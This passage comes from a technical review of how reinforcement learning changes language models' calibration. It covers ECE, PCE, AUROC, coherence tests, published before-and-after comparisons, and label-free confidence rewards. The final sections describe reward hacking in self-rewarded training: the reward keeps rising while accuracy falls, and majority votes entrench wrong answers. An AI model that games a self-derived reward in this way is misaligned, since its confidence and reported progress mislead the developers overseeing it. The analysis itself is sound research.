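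*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that both common ways of approximating semantic entropy underestimate it. Small samples probably contribute because they miss rare meanings. Ten samples will miss a meaning with a probability of 5% about 60% of the time, and fifty will miss it about 8% of the time.

The tool that marks answers right or wrong can distort AUROC too. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random marking errors only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5, while errors that correlate with the confidence signal favour some signals over others. Answer length often causes this correlation, because whole-answer probability and some popular marking formulas based on word overlap both penalize long answers. Answer length alone looked like a competitive confidence signal under such formulas,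 but it ranked last when a language model did the marking.

Reinforcement learning can change the length of answers, so a marker biased by answer length could produce a change in AUROC unrelated to confidence. Santilli and colleagues compared marking methods with human judgements of 450 answers and found that language-model judges agreed with people best. They still advise checking the judge against people on each new task, and warn that errors may correlate if the same model both marks the answers and supplies the confidence.

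### Why a lower ECE can be bad news

ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises. Suppose an underconfident model has a confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.80 in every group, and training moves them to 0.95 and 0.85. ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.10, although the model has become overconfident. Ma and colleagues therefore also report positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy:

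PCE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × (mean confidence in group − accuracy in group), summed over the overconfident groups.

In the example, PCE rises from 0 to 0.10. But PCE can change even when confidence doesn't. If confidence stays at 0.95 while accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.70, PCE and ECE both fall from 0.35 to 0.25. Mean confidence and accuracy should therefore appear separately next to both scores.

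By this definition PCE can't exceed ECE, because it sums only some of the terms in ECE. Yet Ma and colleagues report a PCE of 0.362 and an ECE of 0.248 for the same model. Their PCE values therefore aren't comparable with ones computed from the formula, possibly because they averaged over only the answers in overconfident groups.

ECE is also a poor guide if the first checkpoint is already very overconfident. In the experiment by Sumit and colleagues, the original model had a mean confidence of 0.963 and an accuracy of 0.573, so almost anything that lowered its confidence would improve its ECE. Sumit and colleagues first rescaled the model's confidence to match its accuracy on half of the questions, then applied the same rescaling to later checkpoints and tested them on the other half. After five rounds, raw ECE had risen by only 0.015, but the rescaled confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.049.

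AUROC can miss a drop in accuracy among the most confident answers. In the same experiment, it barely changed, from 0.711 to 0.704, but accuracy among the most confident fifth of the answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. This drop matters for a system that shows confident answers without review. Rounding can also create false ties between confidences. When stored as ordinary probabilities, 283 of the 600 confidences were at least 0.999999, so Sumit and colleagues kept exact log probabilities instead.

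### How much of a change is noise

Even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE above zero on a finite test. With questions spread evenly over ten confidence groups, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.03 for 1,000 questions and about 0.10 for 100. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves that measured ECE overestimates the true error of the grouped confidences on average. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) shows that this bias varies with the number of groups and how they are drawn. Both checkpoints therefore need the same questions and the same grouping rule. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives confidence intervals for a squared version of ECE.

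For the change in AUROC, a paired bootstrap is simpler. The developer draws 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000 in the test, with repeats allowed, and computes the difference in AUROC between the two checkpoints on that sample. After the developer repeats this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. The interval applies only to these two checkpoints, so to learn what a training recipe usually does, the developer also has to repeat the training with different random seeds.

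### A worked example

Suppose a checkpoint answers 1,000 questions with an accuracy of 0.60 and a mean confidence of 0.62. Reinforcement learning then raises accuracy to 0.70 and mean confidence to 0.95. The table gives two invented outcomes for how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Its last row assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers are each normally distributed, with equal spread, on a suitable scale.

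| | Before | After, ranking kept | After, ranking lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AUROC (approximate 95% interval) | 0.75 (0.72–0.78) | 0.75 (0.72–0.78) | 0.55 (0.51–0.59) |
| Mistakes among the 200 least confident answers | 144 of 400 | 120 of 300 | 71 of 300 |

ECE is at least 0.25 in both outcomes, so it could easily fail to distinguish them. But if the system withholds its 200 least confident answers, it catches 120 mistakes when the AUROC is 0.75 and only 71 when it is 0.55. Withholding 200 answers at random would catch 60.

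If AUROC stays at 0.75, the developer can recalibrate by using half of the labelled questions to measure how often answers at each confidence level are right, then checking the corrected probabilities on the other half. Temperature scaling makes a similar correction with a single parameter. The probabilities remain useful, but any threshold set before the training has to change.

If AUROC falls to 0.55, recalibration would move nearly every confidence close to 0.70. The ECE would look excellent, but the signal would still miss most mistakes. The developer should abandon that signal, though others from the same checkpoint may still be useful. On the questions where all ten of Liu's samples agreed, agreement couldn't separate correct answers from wrong ones because it was the same for every question, but token entropy still had an AUROC of 0.60.

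AUROC can fall because training made the model's confidences less informative, or because it corrected the mistakes that were easy to detect and left the confident ones. To check, the developer can compute AUROC using the old checkpoint's confidences and the new checkpoint's right and wrong answers. If the result is as low as the new checkpoint's own AUROC, the remaining mistakes are harder to detect. A monitor will be less reliable in either case, but the cause matters for deciding whether to change the training.

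Using confidence as a reward requires one more test, because pooled AUROC is a poor measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers to the same question. With the 50 samples already collected, the developer can pair right and wrong answers to each question and count how often the right one has the higher confidence.

### Coherence tests

A signal can have a good calibration score and still not behave like a probability. Matta and colleagues argue that confidences should also be coherent, meaning they fit together as the rules of probability require. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 in its answer to "Where was the director of this film born?" but only 0.6 when the question names the director. Answering the first question correctly requires getting the director's birthplace right, so the model's confidence in that answer shouldn't be higher than 0.6.

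The classic objection to such numbers is that they allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) measures incoherence by the size of the best Dutch book. In the example, someone who trades at the model's probabilities would buy a ticket for $0.80 that pays $1 if the full answer is right, and sell one for $0.60 that pays $1 if the birthplace is right. The full answer can be right only if the birthplace is, so whenever the trader collects $1 they also owe $1, and they always lose at least the $0.20 difference in price.

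Matta and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model, with 16 samples per question:

- The confidences in all the different answers to a question should add up to 1. For stated confidence, the total missed 1 by about 5 on average. Agreement passes automatically, because its shares always add up to 1.
- Confidence in a two-step question shouldn't exceed confidence in its second step alone. Agreement broke this rule on 31% of questions.
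- Rewording a question shouldn't change the confidence. Agreement changed by 0.16 on average.

Sampling noise could explain much of the last two results. If the true agreement is 0.7 on both versions of a question, two sets of 16 samples will break the two-step rule about 42% of the time by chance, and their measured agreement will differ by 0.13 on average. Matta and colleagues reply that sensitivity to meaning-preserving changes grew when they increased the number of samples from 4 to 16, but that doesn't show how much of the 31% is noise.

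Even so, unlike ECE and AUROC, the coherence tests of totals and rewording don't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer can run them on real users' questions. Coherence tests can also reveal flaws in signals that do well on ECE and AUROC. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that methods with good calibration or discrimination often failed when the prompt changed, or barely reacted when the answer's meaning changed. Training may also improve coherence. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, another version of the same work, Matta, Naphade and Zou penalized a model for allowing Dutch books, which improved coherence more than training on the Brier score did.

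Overconfidence can make some of these tests easier to pass. Stated confidences broke the two-step rule on only 4.9% of questions because nearly all of them were near 0 or 1, and two confidences of 1.0 are always consistent with each other. If reinforcement learning pushes every confidence towards 1, scores on the rewording and two-step tests may improve while confidence tracks correctness less well.

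## What tests before and after reinforcement learning have found

Most published comparisons find that reinforcement learning leaves a model more confident than its accuracy justifies. Few check whether the model is still more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. They also measure confidence in different ways, from the probability of a single letter to agreement among fifty samples, so their numbers are rarely comparable.

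### An early RLHF model that one temperature largely corrected

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that their larger base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. In a quick side experiment, they also tested versions of these models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The RLHF models looked very badly calibrated, but raising the temperature from 1 to 2.5 removed most of the miscalibration on three evaluations.

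For a question with two options, a temperature of 2.5 raises the odds to the power 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4. A probability of 0.95 becomes 0.76, 0.99 becomes 0.86 and 0.999 becomes 0.94. This adjustment undid most of the damage, so RLHF had changed the probabilities roughly as much as lowering the base model's temperature to 0.4 would.

The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty may explain why a single temperature can work. If the reward is correctness, β is 0.32 and the reference model is calibrated, training moves probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90 on two-answer questions to 0.74, 0.89 and 0.99. Recomputing these at temperature 2.5 gives 0.60, 0.70 and 0.87, close to the original values. RLHF rewards what people prefer, not correctness, so the match with the experiment may be partly luck.

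Kadavath and colleagues measured only calibration in this experiment, but the result is also evidence about discrimination. If RLHF had erased the difference between likely and unlikely answers, no temperature could have brought a whole range of confidences into line with accuracy. However, their calibration charts usually count every option on a question, including those the model rejects. Such a chart can look good because the model recognizes implausible options, even if its confidence in the option it picks is a poor guide to which questions it gets wrong.

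Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't correct. Their experiment therefore supports recalibration only for one lightly studied kind of RLHF model from 2022, and it would be risky to assume that recalibration also works after long RLVR training.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the calibration of the pretrained and post-trained models on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A model's confidence here is the probability it gives each answer letter, A to D. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

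A loss of knowledge probably doesn't explain why post-training damaged GPT-4's probabilities. The base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a set of professional and academic exams, and RLHF greatly improved results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A developer who checked only accuracy after post-training would have missed the damage.

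The comparison covers all of post-training, in which OpenAI used supervised examples as well as reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from RLHF. It also doesn't include a measure of discrimination, so it doesn't show whether adjusting the temperature would have corrected GPT-4's probabilities as it did for the earlier models.

### Evidence against blaming RLHF

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, tested each training stage separately and attributed most of the miscalibration to SFT. They started from Meta's base model LLaMA-7B and measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

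For SFT, Zhu and colleagues used two sets of instructions and responses, cut to the same size. A GPT model wrote one set, Alpaca, and volunteers wrote the other, OpenAssistant. Training all the weights on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. OpenAssistant did less harm, and one pass through it even improved calibration on MMLU, although later passes made it worse again. The researchers suspect that Alpaca is more harmful because its examples are so alike.

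They then applied RLHF to the model trained on three passes through Alpaca. ECE didn't rise significantly, even with longer training.

Two features of the experiment weaken this null result. To save computing, Zhu and colleagues ran the RLHF stage with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In their SFT experiments, ECE often rose by only about 0.001 with further passes under LoRA, but it rose visibly under full training, so LoRA may have protected the model during RLHF as well. The feedback was also unusual, because GPT-4 rather than people ranked the responses for the reward model.

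A proper scoring rule favours accurate probabilities only on text like the training data, so their finding about SFT need not contradict the theory that such a rule keeps a model calibrated. A model that sees the same small set of examples several times can memorize them and become overconfident on similar text. Calibration worsened with more training in nearly all of the SFT runs, which fits this explanation. Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers of image classifiers care about the error rate and often keep training after the loss on test data has started to rise, whereas developers of language models usually stop before that. Making several passes over a small instruction dataset is closer to the classifier case.

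A second study used the same base model and got different results. Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 12,000 instruction examples, then ran RLHF from both the base model and the fine-tuned one. They also tested their own method, SuperHF, which samples several answers, keeps the one the reward model scores highest and trains on it with a supervised loss and a KL penalty. The table gives the mean squared distance between each model's calibration curve on MMLU and the diagonal, so lower values mean better calibration.

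| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B base | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| Fine-tuned on instructions | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

Instruction tuning improved calibration here, while Zhu and colleagues found that it mostly made calibration worse. RLHF slightly improved the base model's calibration but slightly worsened the fine-tuned model's, whose typical distance from the calibration plot's diagonal rose from 0.09 to 0.10.

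Calibration improved when RLHF started from the base model, but this is weak evidence about successful RLHF because that run barely raised the reward. Training from the fine-tuned model raised the reward much more, so the small loss of calibration in that run is more relevant. Only 15% of the RLHF runs in the hyperparameter search increased the reward. A run that hardly changes a model's behaviour is unlikely to change its calibration much, and this may apply to other null results with small models.

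Mukobi and colleagues speculate that SuperHF does better because of its supervised loss. That is plausible, but the loss is proper only with respect to the answers the reward model selects, which may not be correct. The result suggests that damage depends on how training uses the reward, not only on whether it uses one.

### Open-ended questions

All of these experiments used the probability of one token. Nakkiran and colleagues instead used agreement among 50 sampled answers, and compared base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked the models to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning. The questions came from two mathematics sets, a trivia set and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because they were hard for OpenAI's models.

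Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. The loss of calibration in the earlier studies was therefore probably not specific to lettered options. But a released chat model usually differs from its base model by several stages of training, so comparing the two doesn't by itself show whether reinforcement learning caused the difference.

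One comparison covered the base model Mistral-7B, a version that had gone through SFT, and a version that had gone through SFT and then DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated, while the DPO model was significantly miscalibrated. So in this family most of the miscalibration appeared after SFT, at the DPO stage, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found with Alpaca. The two results are compatible if the harm from SFT depends on the data and the number of passes. DPO doesn't sample new answers during training, so the Mistral result is evidence about preference training, not about reinforcement learning in the narrow sense.

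Reasoning before answering made the base models underconfident on mathematics. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on the school problems in GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, which consists mainly of competition problems. Whether they were underconfident or overconfident depends on the difficulty of the questions, so a developer who tested only the easier set could conclude that post-training had made the models too cautious.

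The difficulty of the questions also limits how large the calibration error can be. A model that is always fully confident has an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy. Its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, yet its ECE is only 0.05 on questions it gets right 95% of the time, compared with 0.60 at 40% accuracy. Among the overconfident set-ups, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little relationship between accuracy and calibration error beyond what this limit imposes.

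The size of a base model made no clear difference to calibration in these tests, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. But on multiple-choice questions, both Kadavath and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found that larger base models were better calibrated. Zhu and colleagues' models, which had 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all scored close to chance on MMLU, so the larger ones were better calibrated because they were less confident in their answers, not because they knew more. A small base model can therefore look badly calibrated on lettered options before any reinforcement learning, which leaves less damage to detect by comparing the model before and after training.

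Nakkiran and colleagues didn't measure discrimination, but they cite Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), who concluded that chat models' probabilities, though miscalibrated, still predict whether a multiple-choice answer is correct. This agrees with the temperature result from 2022 and suggests that preference training distorts the values of token probabilities more than their order. None of the preference-training comparisons above tested stated confidence, which preference training could affect differently, partly because reward models may favour confident wording.

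### Confidence under RLVR

Ma and colleagues tracked confidence through a single RLVR run, in which they used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode off, on the DeepScaler set of mathematics problems. They tested the model by sampling eight answers to each problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and positive calibration error, their measure of overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

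Confidence rose by twice as much as the error did, which suggests that better accuracy offset about half of the increase. The test has only 30 problems, so getting one more problem right in every sample would raise accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. A 0.05 change in the error is equivalent to one and a half problems, so the rise in confidence is much clearer than the rise in overconfidence.

It is also unclear what the confidence values measure. Ma and colleagues define confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in the response. For a 1,000-token response to have a product of 0.88, its tokens would need a typical probability of 0.99987. The reported values look much more like an average probability per token.

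If so, the model was less overconfident than it appeared. Most tokens in a mathematical solution are easy to predict from what came before, and their average probability isn't an estimate of the chance that the final answer is right. The gap between 0.88 and the much lower accuracy would then come from comparing two different quantities. The same problem may affect the researchers' finding that every model they tested had an ECE above 0.3 on a different set of competition problems. The trend under GRPO still shows that the model became more certain of its tokens, because the researchers used the same measure throughout.

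The variance of confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. The confidence values of right and wrong answers must therefore have moved closer together. This makes any fixed threshold less reliable, since a small shift in the values now moves many answers across it. A developer can't infer from the drop in variance whether the order of the answers has changed, because AUROC doesn't depend on the scale.

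### What the link between entropy and miscalibration means

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and recorded the average log probability per token of its right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses generally had higher averages than wrong ones. After training, both had risen and the gap between them had narrowed.

Jin and colleagues repeated the training with a term in the objective that rewards or penalizes entropy. A coefficient of −0.001 pushes the model towards entropy collapse, while 0.001 and 0.002 push against it. Overconfidence and the loss of separation were worst at −0.001, followed by ordinary GRPO, 0.001 and 0.002. Entropy collapse followed a similar order. They describe the relationship only as a potential correlation.

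Part of the correlation holds by definition. If a model samples at temperature 1, the expected log probability of the next token equals minus the entropy of the distribution it comes from. When entropy falls, the average log probability of the responses must rise, so we should expect the most collapsed model to look the most confident on this measure.

The narrowing gap doesn't follow from this identity, so it is the more interesting result. But a gap can narrow just because all the log probabilities have shrunk toward zero by the same factor. For example, if right and wrong responses have average log probabilities of −0.30 and −0.40, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10, the AUROC is 0.76. If training divides every value by ten, the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.01 but the AUROC is still 0.76. If the gap falls to 0.01 but the standard deviation falls only to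 0.02, the AUROC drops to 0.64. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs either the AUROC or the spread of each group as well as the averages.

The researchers changed the entropy coefficient directly, so the experiment supports the claim that raising it caused both higher entropy and a wider gap in this model. It doesn't establish that low entropy causes poor calibration, because the coefficient might affect the two separately. Entropy and calibration would be correlated across the four runs in either case. A stronger test would raise entropy in several unrelated ways, such as a higher clipping limit or less weight on positive advantages, and check whether calibration improves each time. It would also need other models, since all four runs started from the same one and trained on the same mathematics problems.

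Jin and colleagues also measured the model's entropy over the words of the prompts. It fell for every kind of prompt, but more for mathematics, the subject of the training, than for other subjects. Tests on questions that resemble the training data may therefore overstate the damage elsewhere. This entropy was only weakly related to whether the model answered an individual prompt correctly, so it would be a poor warning signal.

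### Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions

Developers often follow token entropy during training because it costs almost nothing to compute. But agreement and semantic entropy depend on the spread of final answers, which can shrink while token entropy grows. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, drew 32 responses to each question from several models trained with RLVR and from the models they had started from, on sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and answer entropy fell in every comparison. Token entropy rose in two of the models:

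| Model | Accuracy | Token entropy (nats) | Answer entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO, 32 billion parameters | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Both kinds of entropy fell in the other three models, two called AceReason and one called Skywork. Even in these models, one kind of entropy was a poor guide to the other. Skywork and the smaller AceReason model came from the same starting model, but Skywork ended with lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) and higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50). Both differences were in the same direction on all five sets of problems.

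A short calculation shows how this can happen. The final answer is part of the response, so the total entropy of the response splits into two parts:

H(response) = H(answer) + H(response given the answer).

The left side is also the expected sum of the token entropies. A 5,000-token response at 0.5 nats per token has a total of 2,500 nats. The answer entropy measured from 32 samples is at most ln 32, or 3.5 nats, which is about 0.1% of that total. Nearly all of the token entropy reflects different wordings and routes to the same result. A model can therefore vary its working more while giving the same answer more often. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites a warning from other researchers that most high-entropy tokens are not the ones where a model plans its next step.

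The training recipe probably mattered too. ProRL used several measures against entropy collapse, including separate upper and lower clipping limits, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. DAPO raises the upper clipping limit, which also kept token entropy high in experiments by Jin and colleagues. These measures appear to have prevented collapse at the token level, but answers still became much more concentrated. Wu and colleagues compared complete recipes and note that identifying the responsible component would require matched experiments. A developer who relies on agreement between samples therefore can't take high token entropy as evidence that the samples will still disagree.

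A model can give more concentrated answers without being overconfident. The DAPO model's average answer entropy is 0.61 nats, which is also the entropy of a model that gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% on every question. If such a model is calibrated, a random sample from it is right 58% of the time, close to the 61% in the table. But the average is also 0.61 if the model always gives the same answer on 80% of the questions and has an entropy of 3.05 nats on the rest. If that model were calibrated, it would be right about 81% of the time, so an accuracy of 61% would mean severe overconfidence. Average answer entropy can't distinguish these cases, so a developer has to compare confidence with accuracy question by question.

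Some of the concentration is certainly on wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), answer entropy fell even on questions that the base model almost never got right. Wu and colleagues counted a question as solved if a model gave at least one right answer in many attempts, often thousands. A later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model had not, but failed on 175 that its starting model had solved. On those 175, right answers had become too rare to appear even in a very large sample.

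Wu and colleagues also compared RLVR with SFT, using the same base model and mathematics data for both. On a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, the RLVR model was right more often with one attempt (41% against 36% for the SFT model). With 256 attempts, it solved 55% of the problems at least once, while the SFT model solved 67% and the base model 63%. These results measure variety rather than calibration, but this is one of the few comparisons in which both methods had the same starting point. The gap suggests that the narrowing comes from the reward and not simply from further training on mathematics.

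In the same paper, Wu and colleagues also computed the model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. ProRL training raised the perplexity of Claude's solutions from 1.70 to 2.12 on competition problems that only the starting model could solve, and from 8.76 to 14.91 on problems that neither model could solve. Perplexity fell on problems that only the trained model could solve. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model worse at predicting other models' reasoning on most of these problems, as one would expect once training no longer rewards prediction. Some of the change may reflect style, because the starting model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

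### The leading models of 2026

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers have stopped publishing calibration figures, so there is very little evidence like the GPT-4 comparison for the strongest current models. The GPT-4 result is from March 2023 and covers the probabilities of lettered options. It is not direct evidence about a model that reasons at length after RLVR, or about the percentage that such a model writes when a user asks how sure it is.

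Outsiders can run only half of the before-and-after comparison. With access to a finished model, they can record its stated confidence and sample it repeatedly to measure how often its answers agree. But they can't run the same test on the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning unless the developer releases it. Without that checkpoint, a poor score could result from any stage of training, and a good score may only reflect high accuracy on easy questions. Comparing the score with GPT-4's would also mix the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the confidence signal. Developers have both checkpoints and could run the comparison at modest cost.

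### The comparisons side by side

The table lists what each comparison measured. The column on discrimination has no AUROC in it, and its entries are at best indirect evidence.

| Study | Model | Training compared | Signal | Change in calibration | Change in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Anthropic research models | Base → RLHF | Probability of options | Much worse, but temperature 2.5 largely corrects it | Not measured; the correction suggests that much remains |
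| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Base → all post-training | Probability of options | Significantly worse | Not measured |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | SFT → RLHF with LoRA | Probability of next token or option | No significant change | Not measured |
| Mukobi and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | Base → RLHF | Probability of options | Slightly better (0.0212 → 0.0162) | Not measured |
| Mukobi and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | SFT → RLHF | Probability of options | Slightly worse (0.0081 → 0.0102) | Not measured |
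| Nakkiran and colleagues | Open models, 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | Base → all post-training | Agreement among 50 samples | Often worse, mostly overconfident | Not measured |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Mistral-7B | SFT → DPO | Agreement among 50 samples | Worse | Not measured |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Post-trained → GRPO | Token probability | Overconfidence up (0.312 → 0.362) | Unclear; values closer together |
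| Jin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before → after GRPO | Average log probability per token | More confident in right and wrong answers | Unclear; gap narrower |
| Wu and colleagues | Five RLVR models | Before → after RLVR | Answer entropy over 32 samples | Not measured; answers more concentrated | Not measured |

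## Using a model's own confidence as its reward

Training on labels makes a model more confident as a side effect, while rewarding a model for its own confidence does so directly, in the hope that the answers it prefers are mostly right. Several such methods from 2025 greatly improved mathematical accuracy without labels. In longer runs, however, the reward usually keeps rising while accuracy falls.

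### The main self-derived rewards

He et al. collect the formulas below, where n is the number of tokens in a response, pₜ is the model's next-token distribution at token t, and H is entropy.

| Reward | Method | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | TTRL | 1 if the answer matches the most common answer among the rollouts, otherwise 0 |
| Agreement by meaning | EMPO | Rollouts with the same meaning ÷ all rollouts |
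| Self-certainty | Intuitor | (1/n) Σ KL(uniform distribution ‖ pₜ) |
| Negative token entropy | EM-RL, RENT | −(1/n) Σ H(pₜ) |
| Average log probability | EM-RL | (1/n) Σ ln pₜ(token t) |
| Answer probability | RLSC | Product of all pₜ(token t) |

The last four rewards all use only token probabilities, but they can rank responses differently. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a distribution that gives one token 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has an entropy of 0.17 nats. One that gives two tokens 0.4999 each and the others 0.0001 each has an entropy of 0.70 nats. Negative entropy therefore gives the first distribution the higher reward, but self-certainty gives it to the second (3.6 against 2.1), because self-certainty mostly measures how close to zero the unlikely tokens' probabilities are. Answer probability favors short answers, because it is a product that shrinks with every token.

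TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo et al., 2025) trains a model on the same questions it has to answer. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, scored on the majority answer of 64 samples. It also reports that training without labels, including with Intuitor, often recovers most of the gain from training with true labels, and sometimes all of it.

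He and colleagues ran TTRL on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% when scored on single answers, while a vote over 1,024 samples from the original model scored 50.8%. The difference is about five problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. But any gain over the vote is surprising, because the vote was the only source of labels.

### What a majority vote does to one question

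At the optimum under a KL penalty, a majority-vote reward multiplies the probability of every response that gives the leading answer by exp(1/β), before rescaling. If p is the total probability of the leading answer, one full update gives

p_new = p × exp(1/β) ÷ (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by exp(1/β), whether or not the answer is correct. With β = 1, repeating this raises odds of 1.5 to 4.1, 11.1 and then 30.1, so the answer's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.92 and then 0.97.

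Suppose the model starts out calibrated on two sets of questions, and training doesn't change which answer leads.

| Full updates | Confidence where the leading answer is right 60% of the time | Confidence where it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.994 |

After three updates the model is overconfident by 37 percentage points on the harder set. Agreement among samples also separates the two sets less well, because ten samples would all agree on 72% of the harder questions and 95% of the easier ones.

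The multiplication repeats because He and colleagues measure the KL penalty against the model as it was just before each update. With a fixed reference model, the probability would stop at 0.80. Fixing the reference would hardly help in practice, because most of their experiments have no KL penalty, and at the strength they tried, β = 0.005, a single full update would multiply the odds by exp(200).

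He and colleagues prove that the leading answer's probability converges to 1 under two assumptions: the leading answer stays the same throughout training, and every update raises its probability. These assumptions are not quite enough, because the probability could keep rising but level off below 1. The proof also needs each update to cover at least some fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum. If every update reaches its optimum, the probability left for other answers eventually shrinks by a factor of exp(−1/β) per update. Only the answer becomes fixed, because the responses that give it keep their original proportions relative to one another.

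He and colleagues checked the assumptions on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. For each problem, the "majority" answer had only 7% to 15% of the rollouts at the first step, but it remained the most common answer throughout and had about 99% after 50 steps.

With a normal number of rollouts, the assumption that the leading answer stays the same is much less safe. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a vote among eight rollouts goes to the less likely answer 29% of the time, counting ties as half. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how training then settles on one answer, using three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions with ten options. When two answers start with similar probabilities, sampling noise and the side effects of updates to the other options decide which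 one wins. The outcome is settled early, and in the runs that continued after a decision, the winning answer did not later change on any of 1,792 questions.

A final confidence near 1 may therefore come from a few lucky votes rather than a strong initial preference. Hwang and colleagues forecast the winning options before training, using the initial probabilities and a measurement of how updates to one option affect the others. Their forecasts beat a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, and developers could use them to find the questions that most need a label. The method has so far handled only single-letter answers, without the long reasoning that developers mostly use these rewards for.

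### Rewarding agreement by meaning

EMPO gives each rollout partial credit equal to the share of rollouts with the same meaning, instead of using an all-or-nothing vote. Because it compares meanings, it can handle answers that software can't reduce to a number or a letter. The expected reward is Σ P(c)², summed over the meanings c. It is highest when one meaning has all the probability and semantic entropy is therefore zero, whether that meaning is right or wrong.

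The partial credit makes little difference under GRPO. If ten rollouts fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1 by meaning, EMPO gives the rollouts in these groups rewards of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which GRPO turns into advantages of +0.65, −1.38 and −1.79. A majority-vote reward also gives the first seven rollouts +0.65, but gives each of the other three −1.53. If the rollouts have only two meanings and the groups are unequal in size, both rewards produce the same advantages, because for given group sizes GRPO rescales any two reward values to the same pair of numbers.

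According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), EMPO also filters out questions whose semantic entropy is too low or too high. The upper threshold removes questions on which the model is mostly guessing. But a misconception that appears in seven of ten rollouts can have the same semantic entropy as a correct answer that appears in seven, so the filter can't separate them.

The reward depends on the tool that groups the answers, so the tool's mistakes affect the reward. Liu, for example, found far more agreement when grouping answers by embeddings than by wording. Grouping by embeddings could give full reward to answers that contradict each other, and training might push the model towards vague answers that the tool groups together. This risk follows from the reward's design, but He et al., who derive EMPO's optimum, don't include the method in their experiments.

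Training on semantic entropy also makes it useless as a warning signal. Once the entropy is close to zero on most questions, a developer can't use it to identify the ones the model gets wrong.

### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a collection of about 17,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. They tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, a majority-vote reward worked at least as well as true labels. Later, the reward kept rising while test accuracy and reward accuracy fell. Reward accuracy is the share of rollouts that got the same reward a true label would have given them.

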